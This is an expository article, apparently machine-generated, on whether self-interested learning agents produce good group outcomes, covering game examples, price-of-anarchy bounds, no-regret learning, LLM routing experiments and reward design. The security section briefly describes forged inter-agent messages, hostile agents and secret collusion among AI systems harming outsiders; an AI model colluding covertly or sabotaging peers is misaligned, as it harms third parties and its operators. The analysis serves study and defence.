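# Distributed security of multi-agent learning systems: do good local decisions add up to good group outcomes?

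## Local goals, group goals and what security adds

A multi-agent learning system is a network of programs that share an environment, choose their own actions and change those choices with experience. For example, trading programs bargain on markets, personal assistant programs settle meeting times for their users, and robots divide up the work of a warehouse. The basic question about all such systems is whether the group gets a good result when every agent makes the choice that is best for itself, and whether that result stays good when some agents or the links between them are untrustworthy.

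There is no general answer. Two very small games are enough to show why, but a handful of terms has to come first.

### Agents, objectives and regret

An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and can adapt to what it observes. A heating controller that learns when the tenants come home is an agent, but a thermostat with a fixed switching rule is not, because it can't adapt. Language-model agents, the newest kind, run on a large language model and can use tools and send messages. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it.

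Many agents learn from reward, a number they receive after each action. Over time, they come to favour the actions that brought higher numbers. For example, a delivery robot that gets a point for every punctual parcel learns to prefer the faster route. The lecture course *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes the multi-agent version as the search for optimal decision rules for two or more agents in a shared environment. However, a rule that is optimal for one agent can be bad for the rest.

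Judging a multi-agent system therefore requires two measures. The local objective is the reward or cost by which one agent judges its own choices, such as the number of parcels a robot delivers itself. The group objective measures the outcome for everyone counted, often as a sum, such as all the parcels the fleet delivers. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also distinguishes the utility of each member of a "society" of agents from the return of the society as a whole. Earlier, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, described the engineer's task as setting each agent's reward so that the agents do not "work at cross-purposes" and miss the global goal.

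The two objectives usually differ because of an externality, an effect of one agent's choice on others that the agent's local objective leaves out. For example, a robot that stops in a narrow aisle to plan its route saves itself a detour but blocks three other robots. Economists have long studied externalities in markets. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that decisions to consume, produce or invest often affect people outside the transaction, and prices then fail to capture the full cost.

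A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. When everybody drives on the left, for example, no single driver gains by moving to the right. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. The proof does not show that the equilibrium is a good outcome. Nash also remarked that in a two-player zero-sum game each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but that this need not be true in other games.

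Equilibrium describes a resting point. For an agent that is still learning, the usual yardstick is regret: how much worse it did than if it had played the best single fixed action throughout. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, averages this shortfall over *n* rounds:

$$R_n = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\bigr)$$

where $u_t(a)$ is what action *a* would have paid in round *t* and $a_t$ is the action the agent in fact took. An agent that earned 60 points in 100 rounds, when one fixed route would have earned 80, has an average regret of 0.2. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret goes to zero as the rounds go by, whatever the sequence of payoffs, including a sequence that an adversary picks.

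Low regret sounds demanding, but it is surprisingly easy to achieve. One standard method, exponential weights, picks actions at random with probabilities that grow with their past payoffs. With *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and *h*, its expected average regret over *n* rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. For two actions, payoffs up to 5 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.08 points a round. The learner needs to see the payoff of each action after every round, but it needs no model of the other agents. So it is fairly easy to build agents that do well by their own goals, but this leaves open what happens to the group.

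### A game in which the goals conflict

Suppose two agents, A and B, have different operators and fetch data from the same overloaded server. After a failed request, each can wait a while or retry immediately. Retrying immediately gets an agent served sooner but slows the server for the other. The numbers below are invented payoffs in points, with A's listed first.

| | B waits | B retries at once |
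|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A retries at once** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by retrying and 3 by waiting. If B retries, A gets 1 by retrying and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by retrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both retry and get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Any game with this ranking of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with the usual story, in which a prosecutor offers each of two robbers a deal to confess. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed.

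The table shows the externality. If B is waiting, A gains 2 points by switching from waiting to retrying, and B loses 3. If B is retrying, the same switch gains A 1 point and B loses 4. A's reward does not include B's loss in either case. The price of anarchy is a ratio that measures how large the resulting group loss can get.

Better learning does not raise the agents' joint total. In every round, an agent earns at least 1 point less by waiting than by retrying, so its average regret is at least the share of rounds in which it waits. If its average regret goes to zero, so does that share. The joint total for two successful no-regret learners therefore approaches 2 points a round, out of a possible 6.

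Regret, however, treats the other agent's moves as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that waiting today makes the other more willing to wait tomorrow. Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that if the game repeats with no fixed last round, two players can sustain cooperation by each threatening to stop cooperating permanently once the other defects. An agent needs memory and a recognisable partner to use that threat, and agents in large open networks may have neither.

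Larger groups make cooperation harder in another way. Suppose ten agents each hold one unit of a resource and can put it into a common pool, which triples the contributions and is then divided equally among all ten. Each agent ends with 3 units if everyone contributes, but only 1 if nobody does. Yet each contributed unit returns only 0.3 to its giver, and with a hundred agents it would return 0.03. The giver still gives up a full unit, so the incentive to hold back in this game grows with the number of players, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

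### A game in which the goals agree

Two agents now each choose between a joint task, which fails unless both take part, and a solo task, which either can finish alone. Their payoffs are those of the stag hunt, a game named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

| | B takes the joint task | B takes a solo task |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the joint task** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
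| **A takes a solo task** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents most prefer the outcome in which they work on the joint task together, and this outcome is an equilibrium because neither gains by leaving. Working on two solo tasks is also an equilibrium, because an agent that leaves its solo task while the other stays put drops from 3 points to 0. Measuring regret doesn't reveal the problem, since working alone was the best reply in every round to a partner who always works alone.

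The equilibrium the agents reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will turn up with probability *p*, the joint task has an expected value of 4*p* to A and the solo task a certain value of 3, so A should join only when *p* exceeds three quarters. If A has no idea what B will do and treats both possibilities as equally likely, it works alone. It also works alone if it picks the task with the better worst case.

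The two games fail for different reasons, as becomes clear if each agent receives the pair's total reward instead of its own points. In the server game, the total is 6 when both agents wait, 5 when one waits and 2 when neither does. Waiting is now better whatever the other agent does, so the dilemma is gone. In the joint-task game, the total is 8 for two joint efforts, 6 for two solo ones and 3 for a mismatch. The worse equilibrium survives because an agent that leaves the solo equilibrium alone still lowers its own reward, from 6 to 3, although it is easier to escape, since joining is now better once *p* exceeds three eighths. Shared rewards remove the conflict between agents' goals, but agents still don't know which of several stable arrangements the others are heading for.

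### Whose agents, and which group

Whether anyone can change the rewards this way depends on who owns the agents. A single operator may deploy several agents as a team because the subtasks must happen in different places at once, because the whole problem would be unmanageable for one agent, or because the others can carry on if one breaks down. That operator can set every agent's reward, but it may set them badly and create a prisoner's dilemma within the team.

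When agents serve different operators, each operator chooses its own agent's objective, so there is no obvious way to implement a remedy that requires everyone to adopt the same reward or learning method. But different operators' goals do not always conflict. Rival makers of self-driving cars, for example, both have far more to gain from avoiding collisions between their cars than from risky overtaking.

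Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by how far the agents' objectives agree and whether cooperation among them is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. They use "same" strictly, to cover team members who win or lose together but not two agents that each want a prize only one can win. They allow, however, that miscoordination can also occur where interests overlap a great deal without being identical. The joint-task game meets the strict standard only once each agent's reward is the pair's total.

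They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly differing objectives where at least one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Two agents that both retry at once are in conflict by this definition, since both would be better off if both waited. If A retries and B waits, A gets 5 points and B gets none. This is not conflict, because no other cell of the table helps B without hurting A. It is still a failure to someone who cares about the total, which is below its maximum, or about the worst-off agent, which gets nothing, so "good for the group" has no meaning until one specifies how to combine the members' payoffs.

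Whether an outcome is good for the group also depends on who belongs to the group. In the story of the two robbers, silence is the best outcome for the pair but a poor one for the prosecutor, who gets only token sentences. Suppose the two agents in the server table are instead sellers, with "wait" meaning keeping the price high and "retry at once" meaning cutting it. The sellers together make 6 points if both keep the price high and 2 if both cut it. If high prices leave customers worse off by more than 4 points, then the group that includes customers does better when the sellers fail to cooperate. This case falls under Hammond and colleagues' remaining category, collusion, which is unwanted cooperation among AI systems that is typically secret and harms another party.

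Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the result that people want. This is an expectation, not a finding, but the small games give it some support. In the server game, a more capable agent only learns sooner to retry.

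### What security adds

The discussion so far has assumed that each agent pursues the payoffs in the table and sees the true state of affairs. Security analysis drops both assumptions. Suppose agent B in the joint-task game is hostile and values A's loss. B promises to join, then works alone. B gets 3 points instead of 4, and A gets 0 instead of 4. Equilibrium analysis rules this move out as irrational, but an attacker may accept the lower payoff to hurt A.

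Or suppose both agents are sound and the attacker controls only the link between them. A forged message that B is busy pushes A's estimate of the chance that B will turn up below three quarters, so A sensibly takes a solo task. B hears nothing and turns up for the joint one. The pair earns 3 points instead of 8, though each agent has responded correctly to the information it had. In larger groups, a smaller loss of confidence can cause the same failure. If the joint task needs ten agents and each turns up independently of the rest, every agent must be about 97 per cent reliable for joining to be worthwhile. At 95 per cent all ten should stay away, so a rumour that one member is compromised could be enough to prevent the joint task.

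*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-agent security as the study of security challenges in systems of interacting AI agents, including both teams and agents with competing objectives. The field covers threats that arise or grow when agents exchange messages or change a shared environment, and ways to prevent, detect and govern those threats. It also covers trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, the design of safe protocols and environments for agents, and the points where agent systems interact with users, organisations and public institutions. The definition is based on the premise that security in these systems is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system.

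Such a broad definition needs a limit, or every disappointing group result would count as a security problem. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count a change in the agents' accuracy, agreement or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated property or boundary that the system was supposed to protect. To test whether interaction caused a harm, they propose removing the relation between the agents and checking whether the harm changes. If the harm stays much the same, it came from a weakness in a single agent. If it shrinks, interaction amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination of agents produced it. The test does not work for harms such as collusion or a rigged vote, which cannot be described without the relation.

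Yang and colleagues also ask that anyone who claims a system is secure specify the attacker's position. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes a group of agents that respond to security incidents by sharing evidence, recommended actions and approvals through messages and a shared record. In such a group, an outsider might plant false text in a log that one of the agents reads. Someone with a legitimate account might send the agents misleading requests. An attacker might also take over one of the agents, or alter the shared record without compromising any agent. These examples correspond to the four positions that Yang and colleagues distinguish, and a defence against one may do nothing against the others. For example, vetting each agent before it joins does not protect the shared record.

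Security also differs from safety in the direction of the harm. Hammond and colleagues use "safety" for preventing harm from a system and "security" for preventing harm to it, and observe that the security view starts from the worst case instead of the typical one. An attack can cause any of their three types of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion), and they do not count security failures as a fourth. For example, the forged message made two willing partners miscoordinate, and an intruder among competing sellers could help them collude.

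## How much is lost when every agent optimises for itself

In the server game, two agents each acting in their own interest earned a total of 2 points out of a possible 6. The price of anarchy expresses this kind of loss as a ratio. Where agents have costs, such as travel time, it is the group cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable group cost. A value of 1 means selfish choices lose nothing, and a value of 2 means they can double the group cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

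When agents earn payoffs, it is easier to measure what share of the best possible total they get at equilibrium. In the server game, the only equilibrium gives them a third. In the joint-task game, the worst equilibrium gives them 6 of 8 points and the best gives them all 8. An operator should plan for the worst equilibrium unless it can steer its agents towards a good starting point, in which case it may get the best one.

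### Two road networks

The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic case in 1920. A thousand drivers choose between two roads connecting the same two towns. The wide road takes 1 minute whatever the traffic. The narrow road takes *x*/1000 minutes when *x* drivers use it. Even with every driver on it, the narrow road takes no longer than the wide one, so nobody has a reason to avoid it. All 1,000 drivers take it and spend 1 minute each, for a total of 1,000 minutes.

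With *x* drivers on the narrow road, the total is $x^2/1000 + (1000 - x)$ minutes, which is lowest at *x* = 500. Half the drivers then take half a minute each and the other half take a full minute each, so the total is 250 + 500 = 750 minutes. The price of anarchy is 1000/750, or 4/3. Compared with the equilibrium, the even split makes nobody worse off and saves 500 drivers half a minute each.

The loss comes from an externality, the delay that drivers cause others but ignore when choosing a road. One more driver on the narrow road adds a thousandth of a minute to the trip of everyone already there. With 500 drivers on the road, that adds up to half a minute. Together with the newcomer's own half minute, it equals the 1 minute that the wide road takes. Every driver beyond the 500th adds more to the group's total travel time by taking the narrow road than by taking the wide one. A toll equal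 to the delay they cause would correct the choice.

Improving a network can also cause a loss. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) illustrates this with a paradox discovered by Dietrich Braess. Scaled up to 1,000 drivers, the example has a northern route, with a narrow road followed by a wide one, and a southern route, with a wide road followed by a narrow one. The roads have the same travel times as in Pigou's example. The drivers split evenly, each trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 minutes, and no other arrangement does better.

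Now the city opens a link in the middle that takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads. The first driver to try it needs about 1 minute instead of 1.5, so others follow. A narrow road never takes more than a minute, so nobody has a reason to return to a wide one. Once all 1,000 drivers use both narrow roads, every trip takes 2 minutes, and going back to an old route would take just as long. The total has risen from 1,500 minutes to 2,000, and this time every driver is worse off. For software agents, the new link might be a faster cache or an extra tool.

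### Why linear delays limit the loss

Both examples give a ratio of 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this is the worst possible ratio for a road network of any size or complexity, provided that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and every delay is linear. Linear here means that a road with *x* users takes *ax* + *b* minutes, with *a* and *b* non-negative. Roughgarden (2015) later identified a pattern of proof common to many such bounds, called the smoothness argument, in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*.

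Let *s* be the list of everyone's current choices, $C_i(s)$ the cost to agent *i*, and $C(s)$ the sum over all agents. Let $s^*$ be the best arrangement for the group. Now imagine that agent *i* alone switches to its part in $s^*$ while the others stay put. Its cost would be $C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})$, where $s_{-i}$ stands for the current choices of the others. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every pair of arrangements *s* and $s^*$,

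$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

The left side adds up what the agents would pay in these solo switches. If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are small, there is a limit to how much the others' bad choices can spoil a good choice by one agent. Suppose that *s* is a Nash equilibrium. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
C(s) &= \sum_i C_i(s) \\
&\le \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \\
&\le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).
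\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of the total. The second holds because no agent at an equilibrium can gain by switching alone, and a switch to its part in the best arrangement is one of the switches it could make. The third is the smoothness condition. Subtracting $\mu\, C(s)$ from both sides and dividing by $1-\mu$, which must be positive, gives

$$C(s) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\; C(s^*).$$

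What remains is to find $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for traffic. Take one road that has *z* users now and would have *y* users in the best arrangement. If drivers are negligibly small, each of the *y* drivers who might switch to this road would find it exactly as crowded as it is now, so their trips would cost (*az* + *b*)*y*. Since $(y - z/2)^2$ is never negative, $yz \le y^2 + z^2/4$, and therefore

$$(az+b)\,y \;\le\; (ay+b)\,y + \tfrac14\,(az+b)\,z.$$

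The right side also contains an extra *bz*/4, but the inequality still holds as long as *b* is not negative. The first term on the right side is the road's total cost in the best arrangement, and the second is a quarter of the road's current cost. Summing over all the roads gives $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/4$, so the bound is 1/(3/4) = 4/3. Pigou's example reaches this bound, so no smaller one is possible.

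When there are only a few drivers, a driver who switches to a road makes it noticeably more crowded. The road then has up to *z* + 1 users, so the argument needs a different inequality, $y(z+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 z^2$, which holds for all non-negative integers *y* and *z*. This gives $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, which raises the bound to 5/2. Agents that take up a noticeable share of a resource can get stuck in worse arrangements, because switching to an alternative would make it more crowded.

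Three agents are enough to reach 5/2. Each has a job that it can run on two servers (the short way) or three (the long way). A server takes as many seconds per job as it has users.

| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| **Agent 2** | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| **Agent 3** | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three agents take the short way, no server has more than one user, each job takes 2 seconds and the total is 6. If all three take the long way, every A server has two users and every B server has one, so each job takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds and the total is 15. Agent 1 gains nothing by switching to the short way, because it would be the third user of A1 and the second of B1, and its job would still take 5 seconds. The same is true of the other two, so the long way is an equilibrium and the price of anarchy is 15/6 = 5/2. The short way is also an equilibrium,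 so the price of stability is 1.

### Agents that keep changing their choices

Learning agents may never reach an equilibrium, but the same bound still covers them. The proof uses the equilibrium only in its second line. In a round where some agent could have done better by playing its part in $s^*$, that line fails by exactly the amount the agent would have saved. Averaged over many rounds, this saving is at most the agent's regret, because its part in $s^*$ is one fixed action and regret compares the agent with the best fixed action. The smoothness condition holds for every arrangement, whether or not it is an equilibrium, so the rest of the proof goes through. Over *T* rounds,

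$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s^t) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the average regret of agent *i*. If all the agents are no-regret learners, the last term goes to zero and the old bound remains. The agents don't need to use the same algorithm, which makes the result unusually useful for systems with many operators.

Low regret is still a modest standard, as an example from Roughgarden shows. Four agents each pick one of six servers, numbered 0 to 5, and a server's delay in seconds equals its number of users. When the agents settle on fixed choices, they use four different servers and wait 1 second each. Suppose they instead use only servers 0, 2 and 4 in one round and only 1, 3 and 5 in the next, with two agents sharing a server each time and every possible arrangement occurring equally often. The average wait is then 1.5 seconds. An agent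 that had stayed on server 0 throughout would also have averaged 1.5 seconds, waiting 1 second in half the rounds and an average of 2 seconds in the others. No agent has any regret, although the group waits 50 per cent longer than necessary. An agent that noticed the pattern could always pick an empty server, but regret is measured only against staying on the same server in every round.

### Speed and turnover

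The bound applies sooner when regret falls faster. Suppose 100 agents each choose among ten routes with linear delays, and each agent's cost per round is between 0 and 1. After 10,000 rounds of exponential weights, each agent's expected average regret is at most about 0.03. The total cost per round cannot exceed 100, and the agents' combined regret adds about 4.5 to the bound on it.

Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, obtained a faster rate by accepting a slightly worse ratio. If *n* agents with *d* options each use exponential weights with a learning rate of $\epsilon$, their expected average total cost is at most

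$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu-\epsilon}\,C(s^*) + \frac{n \ln d}{(1-\mu-\epsilon)\,\epsilon\,T}.$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.02, the ratio in the example rises from 2.5 to about 2.58, and the extra term after 10,000 rounds falls from 4.5 to 1.8. Over $T$ rounds, the extra term shrinks as $1/T$, whereas ordinary regret bounds shrink only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Agents that see only the cost of the route they took need more rounds. For the best algorithm that Foster and colleagues give for this case, the bound depends linearly on the number of routes rather than logarithmically.

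Agents can also learn faster by using the last round's losses to forecast the next round's. The last round predicts the next one well when all agents adjust in small steps. *Optimistic Online Learning and Social Welfare of No-Regret Dynamics* (Barakat, 2025) derives better regret bounds for learners that use this forecast against each other than for learners facing an adversary.

The analysis so far assumes a fixed set of agents. In an open network, agents come and go, which may change the best arrangement for everyone, so an agent's part in $s^*$ is no longer one fixed action. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies a model in which each agent is replaced with a small probability after every round and an adversary chooses the newcomers. In large networks with linear delays, the ratio stays close to 5/2 even if the share of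 agents replaced each round is as high as 1 over a power of log *n*, which shrinks slowly as the network grows.

The result requires agents to have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole history, so they must put less weight on old experience. It also requires a nearly optimal arrangement that changes little when one agent is replaced. Lykouris and colleagues found such arrangements with methods from data privacy, since an algorithm that hides each person's data produces an output that barely depends on any one person. Foster and colleagues later showed that simpler learners, such as exponential weights with a little random choice added, can handle even higher turnover.

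### Where the guarantee fails

The loss has no upper limit if delays can rise steeply enough. Suppose that Pigou's narrow road takes $(x/1000)^{10}$ minutes, so that driving it takes almost no time until it is nearly full. Selfish drivers still all take it, for a total of 1,000 minutes, but moving about 213 of them to the wide road would cut the total to about 285. With an exponent of 100, the best total is about 55 minutes, so the selfish total is about 18 times the best one, and higher exponents raise this ratio further. A server close to its capacity behaves in much the same way, since the last few requests cause most of the waiting.

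Roughgarden and Tardos found a different guarantee, which holds whenever delays change continuously and never fall as traffic grows. Selfish drivers then spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would spend if an ideal planner chose their routes. This is somewhat reassuring for an operator with plenty of spare capacity, but less so for one whose servers are nearly full.

The 4/3 and 5/2 bounds can fail even for straight-line delays if the lines are estimated from data, because a fitted intercept can be negative. For example, if a server answers one user in 0.01 seconds and two users in 1.01 seconds, the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.99. Every delay that occurs is positive, but the intercept *b* is negative, so the spare *bz*/4 in the proof is negative too and the proof no longer works. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026)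 shows that the ratio then has no upper limit, even with two agents that have two options each. An operator who relies on either bound should therefore first check that the fitted intercepts are not negative.

Some games are not smooth. When agents build a network by choosing their own links, a mixture of the current network and the best one may be disconnected. If disconnection carries an infinite penalty, no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy the smoothness condition. Roughgarden notes that useful bounds exist for the equilibria of such games, but that they generally don't carry over to no-regret learners.

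The regret condition can fail. If every agent's delay is up to 10 per cent longer than under its best alternative, the bound for a few agents with linear delays rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. If delays are up to twice as long, the bound is 10, and at three times as long these values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ give no bound. A single hostile agent also breaks the condition, but the formula for repeated play limits the damage. With a few agents and linear delays, each unit of average regret adds at most 1.5 units to the group's delay. An agent that jams a road out of spite is also stuck in the jam, so it can do a lot of harm only by accepting a long delay itself. This protection disappears if the attacker escapes the delay, for example by flooding a server with requests and never waiting for the answers.

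The ratio also leaves out anyone whose costs are not in the sum. Auctions show how much depends on who is counted. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that bids half of what the item is worth to it keeps half the value if it wins. If it loses, the price was at least half the value. Either way, its payoff plus the price is at least half the item's value to it. For the bidder that values the item most, this implies that an equilibrium keeps at least half of the best possible total. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) refines the argument to guarantee 63 per cent. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends such guarantees to no-regret bidders whose private values vary from auction to auction.

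The total in these results includes the seller's revenue, so the price only moves money between members of the group. If the bidders collude and all bid close to zero, the seller gets almost nothing, but the total is still as high as possible as long as the item goes to the bidder that values it most.

### Experiments with learning agents

The price of anarchy is calculated from the worst equilibrium, and learning agents in Braess's network have often done better than that. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites experiments in which self-interested reinforcement learners did significantly better as a group than rational agents would. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) reports the same result in a version of the network with two starting points and 100 simulated commuters at each. The commuters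 keep a running estimate of each route's cost, usually take the route with the lowest estimate and sometimes try another at random. Adding a link to this network raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the lowest possible total stays at 300. When all commuters learned at the same rate, the total settled between 300 and 400.

The total did not reflect a lasting inequality between commuters, however. When those from one starting point learned up to five times as fast as the others, they found the new route first and had shorter trips throughout, although the group's total was about the same.

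Michailidis and colleagues also modelled part of the Amsterdam metro, where the price of anarchy is exactly 1. When learning rates were very unequal, the total cost stayed well above the optimum for thousands of rounds. After a hypothetical extension of the metro, it never fell to the optimum for some combinations of rates. This is consistent with the theory, because a price of anarchy of 1 means only that every equilibrium is optimal, and simple trial-and-error learners of this kind have no general guarantee of low regret.

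The loss is even harder to estimate for language-model agents, because their behaviour depends on how the past is described to them. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reports an experiment in which 18 agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose routes for 40 rounds. In the first network, each of two routes has a cost of 210 plus 10 for every user, so an even split gives each agent a cost of 300. The second network adds a bridge, and at equilibrium all 18 agents cross it at a cost of 360 each, about 1.2 times the lowest achievable average.

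In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same costs, an average of 14.8 out of 18 human players took the bridge. A standard no-regret algorithm averaged 13.9. The language-model agents averaged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on the format of their prompts. The average was highest when agents saw a short summary of their own past choices and regrets, which brought them closest to the equilibrium and so to the full loss. It was lowest when they saw a complete transcript with everyone's choices and their own payoffs.

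The complete transcript was not always better for the group, though. In the network without the bridge, agents with full transcripts tended to crowd onto one route, leaving on average only about 15 per cent of them on the other. If 15 agents take one route and 3 the other, the average cost is 340, compared with 300 for an even split. Short summaries brought the agents closer to equilibrium in both networks, which lowered their costs without the bridge and generally raised them with it.

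## Rewards and prices that make an agent's gain the group's gain

Drivers crowd Pigou's narrow road because their local objective leaves out the delay they cause others. A designer can try to add that delay to the objective by changing the agents' rewards or charging them for what they use. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe this as an inverse problem. Economists and biologists usually start from the rules that a system's parts follow and work out what the whole will do. The designer starts from what the whole should do and looks for individual rewards that will produce it, assuming that the agents will learn to earn high rewards.

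Rewards can tie an agent's gain to the group's loosely or tightly. The weakest useful condition is that selfish improvements eventually stop instead of cycling. A stronger condition is that an agent's reward rises exactly when the group objective does. The strongest, which few designs meet, is that every equilibrium is the best outcome for the group.

### Potential games

In a potential game, one shared function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its choice. For agents with costs, this means

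$$\Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) \;=\; C_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - C_i(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are two choices of agent *i* and $a_{-i}$ stands for the choices of the others. The agents don't need to know the function $\Phi$ or care about it.

Suppose the agents take turns, and each moves only if this lowers its own cost. Every move then lowers the potential by the same amount as the agent's cost. Because the potential always falls, the agents can never return to an arrangement they have left. With finitely many agents and options, there are finitely many arrangements, so the moves must end. They can end only where no agent can lower its cost by moving alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. In games without a potential, the moves may never end. For example, if agent A wants to share a server with B and B wants a server to itself, B can keep moving away and A can keep following.

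Road networks are potential games, as the economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973. To get the potential of a road with *x* users, add the delay it would have with one user, with two users, and so on up to *x*. A driver who leaves the road removes the last term of this sum, which is exactly the delay that the driver had there. A driver who joins another road adds a term equal to the delay on that road after joining. In Pigou's example, with *x* of the 1,000 drivers on the narrow road, the potential is

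$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{x}\frac{k}{1000} + (1000 - x) = \frac{x(x+1)}{2000} + 1000 - x.$$

| Drivers on the narrow road | Potential | Total delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 625.25 | 750 |
| 750 | 531.63 | 812.5 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 1,000 |

The potential is lowest, at 500.5, when everyone takes the narrow road. It is the same with 999 drivers there, since the last driver needs 1 minute on either road. The total delay, however, is lowest at the even split. Drivers who start there and switch roads one at a time to shorten their own trips will therefore keep increasing the total delay until they reach the equilibrium.

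The server game from the beginning is also a potential game. Its potential, which rises whenever one agent gains by changing its own action, can be set to 0 when both agents wait, 2 when one retries immediately and 3 when both do. The agents' combined payoffs in these cases are 6, 5 and 2 points. So a potential guarantees that agents eventually stop switching actions for their own gain, but they may stop at the outcome with the lowest combined payoff.

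### Factored rewards and learnability

The designer wants a potential that rises and falls with the group objective. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert call a system of private rewards factored if, whatever the other agents are doing, a change in one agent's choice raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the group objective. At an equilibrium of a factored system, therefore, no agent can improve the group's result by changing only its own choice.

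The simplest factored reward is a team reward, in which every agent receives the value of the group objective. It removed the dilemma in the server game, but in a large group an agent can hardly tell what its own choice contributed.

Suppose each of 100 delivery robots chooses every day between a route where it delivers one parcel and a route where it delivers none. Each robot's reward is the fleet's total for the day, and at first the robots choose at random. A robot's own choice changes that total by one parcel, while the other 99 robots' choices make the total vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about five parcels. With 10,000 robots, the standard deviation is about 50 parcels, so a robot needs about 100 times as many days to learn which route is better.

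Tumer and Wolpert measure this problem with a quantity they call learnability. In simplified notation, the learnability of a reward *g* for agent *i*, when it compares the choices *a* and *b*, is

$$\Lambda_i(g) = \frac{\bigl|\,E[g \mid a] - E[g \mid b]\,\bigr|}{\sqrt{\text{average variance of } g \text{ when } i\text{'s choice is fixed}}}.$$

The numerator measures how much the agent's own choice changes its expected reward, and the denominator measures how much the reward varies for other reasons, mainly because the other agents change their choices. Under the team reward, learnability is about 0.2 for the fleet of 100 and about 0.02 for the fleet of 10,000.

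A reward that depended only on the agent's own choice would have no such noise, and its learnability would be infinite. But such a reward usually can't be factored. If 400 other drivers are on Pigou's narrow road, the group does better when one more joins them, but if 600 are there, it does better when the newcomer takes the wide road. A reward based only on the driver's own choice ranks the two roads the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A reward can be both perfectly learnable and perfectly factored only where each agent's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. The parcel routes meet this condition, but most problems that call for coordination don't.

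### The difference reward

A good compromise is to start from the group objective *G* and subtract the part that the agent can't influence. The difference reward compares the actual result with the result if the agent had been absent, or had taken some fixed default action $c_i$, while everyone else did the same as before:

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

The proof that it is factored takes two lines. Suppose agent *i* switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ and the others stay put. The second term doesn't contain $a_i$, so it cancels:

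$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

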